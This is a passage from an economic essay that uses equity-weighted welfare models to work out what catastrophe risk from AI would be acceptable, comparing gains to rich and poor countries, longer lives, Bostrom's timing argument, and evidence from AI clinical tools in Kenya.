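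The timing of losses also matters. Suppose the poor bloc loses 5% for 20 years and then gains 5% forever. Alonso and colleagues weight each year's utility at 96% of the previous year's. At that discount rate, the path is about as bad as a permanent loss of 0.6%. If the rich bloc gains 14% from the start, the cutoff is 0.39% at η = 1, and at η = 2 no risk is acceptable. Without discounting, the permanent gain would eventually outweigh the early loss. The discount rate dropped out of Jones's model because all the gains arrived at once, but it can change the answer when losses come first.

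A newer IMF model supports the idea of an early setback. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) finds that well-prepared advanced economies adopt AI early and grow faster immediately, while poorer economies adopt it late and first face a rising cost of capital. The paper describes the resulting divergence as temporary but potentially long-lasting.

In the IMF projections by Cerutti and colleagues, by contrast, weaker currencies improve rich countries' current accounts even though these countries invest more in AI. Rich countries then borrow less from the rest of the world or lend it more, so capital does not flow out of poor countries. Alonso and colleagues model AI as a kind of capital that people must save to build, while Cerutti and colleagues model it as a general rise in productivity, much of it in services such as health care that are rarely traded across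 borders. Because economists at the same institution get opposite capital flows, the capital channel is a weak basis for predicting a loss to poor countries.

### Falling export prices

A permanent loss is more likely to come from the *terms of trade*, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. A country whose exports equal 35% of its income loses about 3.5% of that income if its export prices fall by 10% relative to its import prices. A loss of that size cancels the rich bloc's gain at η = 1.

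Alonso and colleagues extend their model by adding a second good and a second type of worker. Robots now replace unskilled workers but make skilled ones more productive, and the developing region specialises in the good that needs more unskilled labour. When robots improve, unskilled wages and the price of that good fall. The lower price discourages investment in the developing region, which gains little from better robots because it uses few of them. If robots replace unskilled workers easily enough, the developing region's GDP falls permanently, while the advanced region makes more of the good itself.

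Korinek and Stiglitz generalise the argument. Over the past half-century, many developing countries grew by exporting the products of cheap labour. Labour-saving technology makes those products worth less, so it can undo some of these countries' gains from trade even if they keep trading as before.

AI can raise output while cutting labour's share of it, and workers lose if the fall in share outweighs the rise in output. Suppose the world produces 100 and labour receives 65 of it. AI raises output to 103.5 but cuts labour's share to 60%. Workers now receive 62.1, which is 4.5% less. Output would have had to rise by 8.3% for them to break even. Inside one country, a government could tax the owners of capital and compensate the workers. A country that sells only labour has no such owners to tax, so the whole country is worse off.

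The loss may shrink with time. Better technology makes capital more profitable, so people accumulate more of it, which tends to raise wages. Korinek and Stiglitz show that if capital and labour were the only inputs, workers would normally end up better off. But if production also needs another scarce input, such as land, minerals or skilled labour, the owners of that input could take more than the total gain, leaving unskilled workers permanently poorer.

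This argument may not hold for today's AI, because Alonso and colleagues note that the price effect reverses if robots replace skilled workers instead of unskilled ones. *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens 2025), a report for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), presents evidence that AI will change jobs in knowledge and communication most and leave manual work largely unaffected. In that case accounting, software and medical advice would become cheaper relative to shirts and coffee, and poor countries that sell shirts and buy software would gain. They would lose if AI also made factory robots good enough to sew, so whether these countries gain or lose from the change in prices depends on whether software or robotics advances faster.

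Exporters of raw materials face the same uncertainty. Korinek and Stiglitz worry that AI will help firms produce more with less oil and other resources, leaving oil exporters unable to pay for imported food. They expected demand for energy to fall on balance. But Schellekens cites International Energy Agency projections that data centres will use nearly three times as much electricity by 2030, and twice as much water. That growth could help countries that export gas, or metals for chips and power lines. It would also raise costs for poor countries that import their fuel, so higher demand for energy would not benefit the poor bloc as a whole.

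### Outsourced services

India and the Philippines have grown partly by answering calls, processing documents and writing software for foreign companies. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* warns that AI will reduce the labour these services need, and so reduce the advantage of countries with cheap labour.

Suppose a call centre in Manila charges an American client $100, all of which stays in the Philippines as wages, rent and profit. An AI system then takes over most of the calls. The centre pays an American company $15 for the system, and the client, which could buy the same system directly, negotiates the price down to $60. The Philippines now keeps $45. The country loses unless the displaced workers and unused offices can earn at least $55 doing something else, or the lower price attracts enough new business to make up the loss.

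The fee for the AI makes such losses easy to miss. *AI as a Service* (2026), from AMRO, which monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, notes that these payments recur and that official statistics often do not identify them separately. The supplier can also raise the price or withdraw access. If the American company later charged $25 instead of $15, the centre might have to pay because it would already have dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

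Even a severe decline in outsourcing would have a limited effect on the global cutoff. Suppose that outsourcing brings in 8% of a country's income, half of that income disappears, and workers replace half of what they lost. The country ends up 2% poorer. A 2% loss in the Philippines, which has fewer than 2% of the world's people, would lower the world's weighted gain at η = 1 by only about 0.03 percentage points. The same percentage loss in India would lower it by about a third of a point. To cancel a 14% gain in the rich bloc, the poor bloc would have to lose 3.5% on average, including all the countries that do little outsourced work.

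### Losses observed and losses predicted

Job losses and falling exports would not be enough to show that AI had made a country poorer than it would have been otherwise, because exports could fall after a tariff or an American recession. AI may also be costing a country income while its jobs and exports reach record levels, if its outsourcing industry grows by 5% a year but would have grown by 8% without AI.

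The Center for Global Development cites estimates that automation could eliminate up to 60% of the jobs in Bangladesh's garment industry by 2030. These estimates cover jobs at risk, but not the new jobs that might replace them or the effect on national income.

UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns more broadly that unmanaged AI could widen the gaps between countries in economic performance, people's capabilities and government. Schellekens distinguishes a "capability gap", in which rich countries capture the gains, from a "vulnerability gap", in which poorer ones cannot cushion the disruption. He names Viet Nam and the Philippines as countries where workers could lose their jobs and the government might lack the money to help them. But both gaps can widen while every country gets richer, and Schellekens also lists a possible boost to annual growth of 2% or more.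 The report is therefore much stronger evidence for divergence than for absolute losses.

Most of the observed harm comes from earlier automation. Korinek and Stiglitz cite a study by the economist Marius Faber, who found that robots in the United States reduced employment in the Mexican regions most exposed to the competition. Yet Calì and Presidente (2022), in *Robots for Economic Development*, found that employment tended to fall where robots spread in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and to rise where they spread elsewhere. Both findings can be true, because a poor country may gain from robots in its own factories and lose from robots in the factories of countries that buy its exports. The rise in employment outside the OECD does not prove that robots caused it, because growing firms buy machines and hire workers at the same time. Neither study measured the effects of generative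 AI.

Economists have observed the loss of some Mexican jobs to robots. The outflow of capital and the permanent fall in GDP are results of models, and the collapse of garment work and outsourcing is a forecast. None of these economists identifies a country that AI has already made poorer as a whole.

If AI doesn't make the poorest countries richer, the most likely outcome may be that it barely affects them. Schellekens puts the productivity gains from AI at 3 to 5% in finance but under 1% in agriculture. A farmer in Malawi who grows maize for her family and neighbours has no export market to lose and little office work for AI to improve. That would protect her from the losses in these models, but she would still share the risk of catastrophe. If the whole poor bloc gained nothing, the global cutoff would be 0.47% at η = 1 and 0.06% at η = 2, so with high weights almost no risk is acceptable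 even if the bloc loses nothing.

The possibility of losses alone would not bring the cutoff to zero. Suppose that the rich bloc gains 14% for certain, while the poor bloc either gains 8%, as under the WTO's divergence scenario, or loses 10%. At η = 1, the expected weighted gain falls to zero only if the chance of the loss is about 64%. The evidence does not support such a high probability of a loss that large. At η = 2, a 46% chance would be enough.

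## When AI multiplies incomes tenfold or more

An AI powerful enough to kill everyone might also raise incomes by far more than IMF and WTO economists project. In their scenarios, no group of countries gains more than about 15%. Jones considers an AI that raises growth to 10% a year, which would make people ten times richer in 23 years. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider growth of 30% a year, which would do the same in about eight years. For gains this large, fixed equity weights give impossible answers, such as an acceptable risk above 100%.

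### Why fixed weights fail

Suppose that AI raises a poor person's consumption from $4,000 to $40,000 a year. With logarithmic utility (η = 1), her first extra dollar is worth ten times as much as a dollar to someone who already has $40,000, but this weight falls to one as her consumption rises to $40,000. A fixed weight based on her initial consumption counts all 36,000 extra dollars ten times, when they should count about 2.6 times on average.

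The short formula for the cutoff, gain divided by v, fails for the same reason. A tenfold rise in consumption is a gain of 900%, so for someone with a v of 6 the formula gives a cutoff of 150%.

Economists have met this problem before when valuing very large projects. Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, show that with logarithmic utility the usual method overstates a benefit by roughly half the proportional gain, so a project that raises consumption by 10% looks about 5% better than it is. They studied global emissions cuts and a hydroelectric dam in Laos, and concluded that the usual method can lead to the wrong decision. Of 103 estimates of the value of cutting carbon emissions in one review, they count 62 that used this method, ignoring the effect of the cuts on future growth.

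For a tenfold rise, the error is much larger. The usual method counts a gain of 9, but utility rises by only 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. Correcting for curvature does not help, because the first correction subtracts half the square of the gain, which turns 9 into −31.5, and further corrections produce even larger swings. The only safe method is to calculate everyone's utility before and after the rise.

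### The exact cutoff

Add up the utility of everyone in the world without AI, and then again with AI if no catastrophe happens. Since death has a utility of zero, a gamble with probability p of killing everyone has an expected value of (1 − p) × U(with AI). It is worth taking if this is at least U(without AI), so

cutoff = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

Jones uses the same formula for a single representative person. With many countries, the global cutoff is still an average of the countries' own cutoffs, as with small gains, but each country is now weighted by its total utility if AI succeeds.

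The utility curve already includes equity weights, with η equal to γ, so there is no need to add separate ones to the sum. Dietz and Hepburn point out that this single number represents aversion to risk, aversion to inequality and willingness to shift consumption over time.

### Tenfold gains with logarithmic utility

In the two-bloc world, a rich person has consumption of 1 and, with v = 6, a utility of 6. A poor person consumes a tenth as much, so her utility is 6 − 2.3, or 3.7. The table compares a future in which AI makes only the rich bloc ten times richer with one in which it makes only the poor bloc ten times richer. The calculations are new and assume that the gains arrive at once and last forever.

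| | Without AI | Only the rich bloc gains tenfold | Only the poor bloc gains tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of a rich person | 6 | 8.30 | 6 |
| Utility of a poor person | 3.70 | 3.70 | 6 |
| Average utility (20% rich, 80% poor) | 4.16 | 4.62 | 6 |
| **Cutoff from adding up utilities** | | **10%** | **31%** |
| Average consumption | 0.28 | 2.08 | 1 |
| Utility of a person with average consumption | 4.73 | 6.73 | 6 |
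| **Cutoff from a representative-agent model** | | **30%** | **21%** |

When only the rich gain, adding up utilities gives a risk cutoff of 1 − 4.16/4.62, or 10%. A representative-agent model, which takes the utility of average consumption, gives 1 − 4.73/6.73, or 30%. When only the poor gain, adding up utilities gives 1 − 4.16/6, or 31%, and the representative-agent model gives 1 − 4.73/6, or 21%.

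The two methods rank the futures in opposite orders. The representative-agent model ranks the rich bloc's gain higher because it is two and a half times as large in dollars. Summing utility person by person ranks the poor bloc's gain higher, because a tenfold rise in income adds 2.3 to anyone's utility and there are four times as many poor people.

Neither bloc would accept a 30% risk for itself in the first future. The rich bloc's cutoff is 28%, and the poor bloc's is zero because its people gain nothing. The representative-agent model's cutoff is higher than both because it assumes a person of average income whose income rises sevenfold, and nobody in this world has that income or that rise. In the second future, a 31% risk would be very bad for the rich, who would gain nothing from taking it. The objection that people in poor countries never agreed to the risk would then apply to people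 in rich ones.

The direction of the change does not depend on poor people having a lower v. If v is 6 in both blocs and for the representative person, adding up utilities instead of using a representative agent still lowers the first cutoff from 25% to 7% and raises the second from 18% to 23%.

With gains this large, sharing even a small part of them also has a large effect. If the rich bloc gave just 5% of its tenfold gain to the poor bloc, consumption in the poor bloc would more than double, and the global cutoff would rise from 10% to 20%. The rich bloc would still consume more than nine times as much as before.

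### When utility has an upper limit

Large enough gains can justify almost any risk with logarithmic utility, but not when γ is above 1. Jones tests several values in a model where consumption grows at 2% a year without AI. He sets v at 6, discounts the future at 1% a year and assumes that 1% of people die each year of ordinary causes. AI either kills everyone immediately or permanently raises growth. These are his cutoffs when AI does nothing to lengthen lives:

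| Curvature γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

At γ = 1 or below, infinite consumption brings infinite utility, so any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable, an implication Jones finds unappealing. At γ = 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of at most 7.1%.

At γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. An average American's utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so without ordinary growth the cutoff would be 1 − 6/7, or 14%. At Jones's discount rate, ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide half of the possible gain anyway, which lowers the cutoff to 7.1%. At γ = 3, the limit is 6.5 and ordinary growth provides two-thirds of the gain.

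Giving more weight to the future lowers these cutoffs further. When Jones reduces the discount rate to slightly below zero, the cutoff for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% at γ = 3. Ordinary growth would eventually give people most of the benefit, so AI's main advantage is speed, which matters less to someone patient. With logarithmic utility, patience can have the opposite effect. Growiec and Prettner find that cutting the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the cutoff for 30% growth from 45% to 88%, because utility keeps rising with consumption and the faster economy's lead grows every year.

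An upper limit on utility also changes who has the most to gain. At γ = 2, a tenfold rise in consumption adds 0.9 to the utility of a person at the American average and 9 to that of a person with a tenth as much. Even infinite consumption would add only 1 for the American. A tenfold rise could give a poor family a comfortable home, enough food and good health care, while someone who already has these has few important things left to buy. With logarithmic utility, both people would gain 2.3 from the tenfold rise. So the higher γ is, the more AI's value depends on whether it enriches poor countries.

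The same is true among Americans. Leaving out ordinary growth, a person with average consumption would accept a 14% risk of death for infinite wealth at γ = 2. Someone with half the average would accept 29%, and someone with twice the average only 7%. (These are calculated from Jones's formula.)

### Why another model gives 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner reach a much lower cutoff than Jones's 4.9%. In their baseline, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and γ is 1.5. A risk of immediate extinction is then acceptable only if it is below 0.28%. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028%, but its table and summary give 0.28%.) One would expect a higher cutoff than Jones's, because their growth rate is higher and their utility curve is less bent than his at γ = 2.

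The difference comes from how much they assume people value being alive. Jones starts from a v of 6. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at subsistence, the least consumption a person can survive on, and measure consumption in multiples of it. Their cutoffs imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, which gives a v of around 430. For a person with $40,000 a year, a year of life would be worth about $17 million, and subsistence would be less than a dollar a year.

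If v is 6 and everything else in the baseline stays the same, the cutoff rises to about 16%, so this assumption lowers the cutoff by a factor of more than 50. It matters much less with logarithmic utility, where 47,000 times subsistence implies a v of only 11.

A high v might still make sense for extinction. Growiec and Prettner note that people may fear the end of humanity more than their own deaths, partly because they hope their children will outlive them. But Growiec and Prettner do not derive their v from this fear, and they suggest accounting for it through the discount rate. So their 0.28% is better read as a result of where they set subsistence than as an estimate of how much people dread extinction.

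Their result is also very sensitive to γ. With the same growth and discount rates, the cutoff is 45% at γ = 1 and about 0.001% at γ = 2. They consider values above 1 more realistic, citing studies of individual behaviour. But they warn that the decision to build a dangerous AI may fall to a few political leaders or executives who are unusually willing to gamble.

Their numbers are calculated as if humanity were a single consumer, so they cannot depend on which countries gain. But the paper also describes a Rawlsian planner, named after the philosopher John Rawls, who cares only about the worst-off person. If AI made only the rich bloc ten times richer, this planner would accept no risk, because the worst-off person would gain nothing.

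### Lives with a negative value

The negative v that Jones's American calibration gives to poor people becomes a serious problem in a calculation across many countries. His formula is

v = 7c − 1 at γ = 2, and v = 6.5c² − 0.5 at γ = 3,

where c is again consumption as a multiple of the American average. At γ = 2, v is negative for anyone with less than one-seventh of American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. At γ = 3, it is negative below about 28%, or $11,000 a year. India and Nigeria are well below both thresholds at market exchange rates. The model would then count the deaths of most people there as gains.

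In the two-bloc world at γ = 2, a rich person's utility is 6 and a poor person's is 7 − 10, or −3. The average is 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 3, or −1.2. Human extinction has a utility of zero, so in this model it is better than the present. If AI makes only the poor bloc ten times richer, the average rises to 6 and the cutoff is 1 + 1.2/6, or 120%.

If AI makes only the rich bloc ten times richer, the mistake is harder to notice. The average rises from −1.2 to −1.02, and the formula gives a cutoff of −18%. Under the model, the gamble is now worth taking at any risk, and it scores higher the likelier extinction is, but an analyst might read the negative cutoff to mean that no risk is acceptable.

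The problem does not show up in a representative-agent model, because the average person in this world has a consumption of 0.28 and a utility of 3.4. It appears only in a model that separates rich and poor people.

People in poor countries do pay for safety and health care, so it is the formula that needs repair.

### Three repairs

The simplest fix is to use *country-specific values of life*. The curve keeps its shape, but each country gets its own constant in place of Jones's 7, chosen so that v matches the evidence for that country. If v is 6 in the poor bloc, the bloc's constant is 70 and a poor person's utility is 60.

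Another fix is to add a *subsistence term*, as Growiec and Prettner do, which sets everyone's utility to zero at subsistence, so every life above that level counts as worth living. If subsistence is $800 a year, or 2% of American consumption, the constant is 50 in both blocs.

The third repair, *equal value per life*, divides each person's utility by her own utility today, so that a year of anyone's present life counts the same. AI's benefit to each person is then the percentage by which it improves her life.

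Here are the cutoffs for the two tenfold examples at γ = 2, all newly calculated:

| Repair | v, rich bloc | v, poor bloc | Value of a poor person's year relative to a rich person's | Cutoff if only the rich gain tenfold | Cutoff if only the poor gain tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country-specific, same v | 6 | 6 | 10 | 0.4% | 13% |
| Country-specific, lower v for the poor | 6 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 31% |
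| Subsistence at $800 a year | 49 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Equal value per life, same v | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2.9% | 11% |

In every row, the poor bloc's gain justifies more risk than the rich bloc's, although it is less than half as large in dollars. It justifies from about four times as much risk under equal value per life to more than thirty times as much with country-specific values.

These figures are too high for an AI that raises growth gradually, because incomes would also rise without it. With Jones's growth and discount rates and a v of 6 in both blocs, the country-specific repair gives a cutoff of 4.8% if only the poor bloc's growth rises to 10% a year, and 0.1% if only the rich bloc's does.

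Each repair has a drawback. In the first row, a year of a poor person's life counts ten times as much as a year of a rich person's, because its money value is a tenth as high but each dollar counts 100 times as much at γ = 2. This reverses the complaint that Indian officials made about the IPCC's values of life. Once AI has made the poor bloc ten times richer, people in both blocs live on $40,000 a year, yet the formula gives the formerly poor a utility of 69 and everyone else 6. This gap is absurd because it comes from a constant that stands for living in a poor country, and the country is now rich.

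The subsistence term avoids this because everyone has the same utility curve. But it raises v for Americans to 49, eight times what their behaviour suggests. At γ = 2, v can be 6 only if subsistence is one-seventh of American consumption, the level below which Jones's model gives negative values. A single curve of this shape cannot fit both American spending on safety and the fact that people on $4,000 a year want to live. Jones's calibration fits the spending, and Growiec and Prettner's fits the desire to live.

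Equal value per life will appeal to people who object to valuing some lives above others. But it gives less weight to poor people's gains, since a dollar in the poor bloc starts out counting 10 times as much as one in the rich bloc, rather than 100 times. After the tenfold rise, an extra dollar to a formerly poor person would count only a tenth as much as one to a rich person with the same income.

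A more promising approach may be to let the curvature change with income. For example, utility could be logarithmic up to the American average and follow Jones's curve for γ = 2 above it, with the two curves meeting smoothly. Every life with more than about $100 a year then has a positive value, v is 6 for the rich bloc and 3.7 for the poor one, and utility still has an upper limit. Nobody has measured how utility behaves far above today's American incomes, so the place where the curves meet is a guess. With this combined curve, the cutoff is 31% if only the poor bloc becomes ten times richer and 4% if only the rich bloc does. Even infinite consumption for the rich bloc would raise the 4% to only 4.6%.

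## When the gain is longer life

AI might also cure diseases or slow ageing, and longer life can justify much more risk than a rise in income of the same proportion. Suppose that a person has 40 years left to live and that AI would add four more. If the catastrophe has probability p, she expects (1 − p) × 44 years with AI and 40 without it, so she gains as long as p is below about 9%. For modest gains, the cutoff is roughly

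years added / years remaining,

which gives 10% here. The value-of-life ratio, v, has dropped out, because a year of life has the same money value whether AI adds it or the catastrophe takes it away. An income gain still has to be divided by v. With v = 6, 10% more income justifies a risk of only 1.7%.

A person who gets both benefits can add the two cutoffs, as long as the gains are modest. For someone with 40 years left, a 1% risk of death reduces life expectancy by about five months.

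### Jones's calculation with lower mortality

Jones added health to his model by assuming that AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With growth of 10% a year, the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 29% at γ = 2 and from 1.9% to 26.5% at γ = 3.

Health gains alone account for most of the 29% cutoff. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2%, Jones's formula would give a cutoff of about 26%. At γ = 2, even infinite wealth would raise the utility of a year of an average American's life only from 6 to 7, while an extra year of life would add at least 6. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as existential risk, since both change how long people live, and a year of life doesn't lose value as people get richer.

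Jones shows in a simpler example that, without discounting, doubling everyone's life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50%. The cutoff in his main model is lower because many of the added years come a century or more from now, when discounting makes them count for less.

Discounting the future less therefore raises the cutoff, whereas it lowered the cutoff when AI brought only wealth. With infinite consumption, halved mortality and γ = 2, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91% when Jones reduces the discount rate to slightly below zero. But this result depends partly on counting people who do not exist yet, because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. The 91% is therefore not a reliable figure for anyone who doubts that adding people makes the world better.

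His assumption about mortality is also generous. People in the model face the same risk of death at every age, so halving the risk doubles their life expectancy. In reality, an adult's risk of death doubles roughly every eight years. Halving it would make a 48-year-old about as safe as a 40-year-old is now, which would add around seven years to her life. If she has 40 years left, she would accept a catastrophe risk of about 15% for that gain. AI would have to slow ageing to double her remaining years.

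### Where the extra years go

Jones's cutoffs apply to one representative person, so they can't show who lives longer. In the two-bloc world with v = 6, an unweighted calculation values a year of a poor person's life at a tenth of a year of a rich person's, while equity weighting with η = 1 values the two equally.

Suppose that everyone has 40 years left. AI could add more years in the poor bloc, for example by helping nurses recognise pneumonia in small children. Or it could produce a longevity treatment that costs $20,000 a year, which someone on $40,000 might just afford and someone on $4,000 could not. These are the global cutoffs, newly calculated with the short formula:

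| Years AI adds | Unweighted | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in the rich bloc, 4 in the poor bloc | 4.6% | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| 4 in the rich bloc, 1 in the poor bloc | 7.9% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| 4 in the rich bloc, none in the poor bloc | 7.1% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

(The exact cutoffs for the top row are slightly lower, at 4.4% without weights and 7.8% at η = 1.)

At η = 1, the cutoff is the average number of years AI adds per person, divided by 40. In the top row the average is 3.4 years, so the cutoff is 8.5%. An analyst who counted years of life instead of dollars would get the same cutoff without weights.

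The direction of the effect is also more certain than it was for income, because v now affects only how much each bloc counts in the average. With logarithmic utility, v is 3.7 in the poor bloc, but the weights still raise the cutoff in the top row from 4.0% to 7.8%.

Small differences in added lifespan can outweigh large differences in income gains. In the WTO's divergence scenario, the rich bloc gains 14% and the poor bloc 8%, so with v = 6 the poor bloc's own cutoff is one percentage point lower. If AI also lengthened lives in the poor bloc by five months more than in the rich one, the two cutoffs would be equal and equity weights would have no effect. Under catch-up, where the rich bloc's income rises by 12% and the poor bloc's by 15%, about ten weeks of extra life for the rich would cancel the poor bloc's advantage. If AI changes how long people live, a GDP forecast is therefore a poor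 guide to whether equity weighting raises or lowers acceptable risk.

### Bostrom's argument for building superintelligence soon

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years, so building the superintelligence would increase expected years of life at any catastrophe risk below 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would still be 33%. Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

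The 97% cutoff comes from Bostrom's simplest model, and he does not recommend accepting such a risk. Discounting alone, at 3% a year, lowers the cutoff to about 44%. Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make AI safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months without discounting and 2.6 years with discounting at 3%.

Bostrom thinks that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. People who are old or sick may die before a safer AI arrives, and people whose lives are hard lose less if the launch goes badly. A planner who gives priority to people who are worse off, as prioritarians do, would choose an earlier date, because these people "have less to lose and more to gain".

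Bostrom considers the objection that poor countries have younger populations, so people there might have more years left and more reason to wait. Life expectancy at birth can be over 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest, and he says this gap narrows but does not close when one compares average remaining years. I doubt this holds everywhere. On rough UN figures, the median Ethiopian is about 19 and can expect about 50 more years, while the median Japanese person is about 49 and can expect fewer than 40. Four added years would increase the Ethiopian's remaining years by about 8% and the Japanese person's by more than 10%. This doesn't affect the argument that poor people's lives are harder, but the argument that they have less time to wait would not apply to Ethiopia.

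A bigger problem is who gets the treatment. Bostrom notes that citizens of the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but he leaves this outside the scope of his paper. His argument that poor people have more to gain therefore assumes that the benefits reach them. If they don't, poor people bear the same risk and gain nothing, and giving priority to the worse off becomes a reason against taking the risk.

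In the two-bloc world, with Bostrom's lifespans and a discount rate of 3%, the cutoff is 44% if everyone gets the treatment. If only the rich bloc gets it, the cutoff is 36% without equity weights and 14% at η = 1, and the poor bloc's own cutoff is zero.

Without discounting, even equity weights do little to protect poor people. If only the rich bloc gets the treatment, the cutoff at η = 1 is 87%, because 1,360 extra years for a fifth of humanity outweigh almost everything else in the sum. Equity weights correct only for differences in income, so they do not treat a person who will live to 1,400 as better off than one who will die at 70. A more acceptable answer would require giving less value to each additional century or giving priority to people with short lives.

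A reader on the forum LessWrong, smith sfu ca, asked why Bostrom's calculations assume that everyone lives longer, when elites or a single country might keep the treatment to themselves. The reader imagined that only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires would live to age 1,400. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four and a half hours, and the cutoff at η = 1 would be about 0.001%.

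### Criticism of the argument

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only the people alive today, although extinction would also prevent all later lives. Bostrom has explained in the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not endorse counting only present people as the whole of ethics. He thinks the view's implications are worth working out because it might deserve some seats in a "moral parliament" of competing views.

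Even a little concern for future people lengthens the best delay considerably. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the case in which the best delay was eight months, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make the future safer, and the delay rose to 11 years. People would still expect to live about 1,000 years, so they would be far better off than they are today.

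Häggström also doubts that ordinary people want what Bostrom's model assumes. He thinks most people would be baffled if asked what risk of being killed by AI they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom agrees that people care about more than how long they themselves live. In his paper he argues that concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, since people who want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake may want an earlier one for their parents'. That argument does not cover people who want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died.

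The objection about consent matters most for poor countries. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. In the two-bloc world, no majority is possible without the poor bloc. When the researcher Jan Kulveit complained that Bostrom's surgery analogy leaves out the patient's preferences, Bostrom answered that one can analyse a decision without settling who should make it, just as a patient can consult a risk analysis before choosing. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation. But the patient who risks dying in surgery is also the person it might save, so the analogy fails for people who would never get the treatment.

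Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simple model would accept killing 97% of people if the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what is acceptable, and that it ignores how benefits and deaths are distributed. He added that one might object to killing a random share of people even if the average outcome were the same as in his gamble. Likewise, the equity-weighted cutoffs would not justify an AI that made the rich live longer but was certain to kill people elsewhere.

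### What AI has done in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence on whether AI can improve health in poorer countries comes from Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers there see patients without a doctor, and a tool called AI Consult checks their notes as they work, showing a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a possible mistake is. Michigan Public (2026) described a clinical officer who heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest. She said the tool helped her catch a heart defect she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist later confirmed the defect.

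*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covered almost 40,000 visits. Penda randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the tool, according to Citizen Digital's *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*. Those with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. At Penda's scale, that would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in about 29,000. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, helped run the study, so independent confirmation was important.

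A later trial measured patient outcomes, and the health non-profit PATH (2025) described it as the largest of its kind in Africa. It enrolled nearly 10,000 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it, then counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency admissions and deaths.

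ReachMD reported that treatment failed in 2.2% of cases with the tool and 2.0% without it. But after adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Clinicians who used the tool did keep better notes and make better treatment plans.

These results are compatible. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover within two weeks whatever the clinician does, so failure to recover is already rare and reducing errors may have little effect on it. A two-week trial also cannot detect benefits that appear years later, such as those from better control of high blood pressure. But the cutoff depends on years of life, not the quality of notes, and nobody has yet shown that the tool makes people in Kenya live longer.

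The tools can also give bad advice. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study at 16 Kenyan clinics in which an AI system made harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits, most often about medication. Clinicians followed at least part of the harmful advice in 59% of those visits, or nearly 5% of all visits. Follow-up confirmed no harm to patients, but a tired clinician in a clinic with less supervision might have caught fewer mistakes.

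Patients can also lose access. *IyàwóBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models assess patients with fever in Nigeria, notes that the British company Babylon Health ended its service in Rwanda in 2023 after collapsing financially. An extra year of life that depends on a foreign company's survival should count for less than a full year in the calculation.

### How quickly medicines reach poor countries

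New treatments have often taken a decade or more to spread. Effective combinations of HIV drugs became available in rich countries in 1996, and American deaths from AIDS fell by almost half the following year. The drugs cost more than $10,000 a year per patient. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for about $350, but in 2002 only around 50,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa received treatment, although more than 20 million had the virus. Foreign donors then paid to expand treatment, and by 2012 more than seven million people there were taking the drugs.

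Other medicines have followed different paths:

| Medicine | First wide use in rich countries | Spread to poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Hib vaccine for infants, against a cause of meningitis | About 1990 | Most of the poorest countries adopted it after 2000 |
| Newer pneumococcal vaccines | 2009–2010 | Kenya began using one in 2011 |
| COVID-19 vaccines | December 2020 | Fewer than 10% of people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021 |
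| Lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV | June 2025 | First doses reached Zambia and Eswatini in November 2025 |

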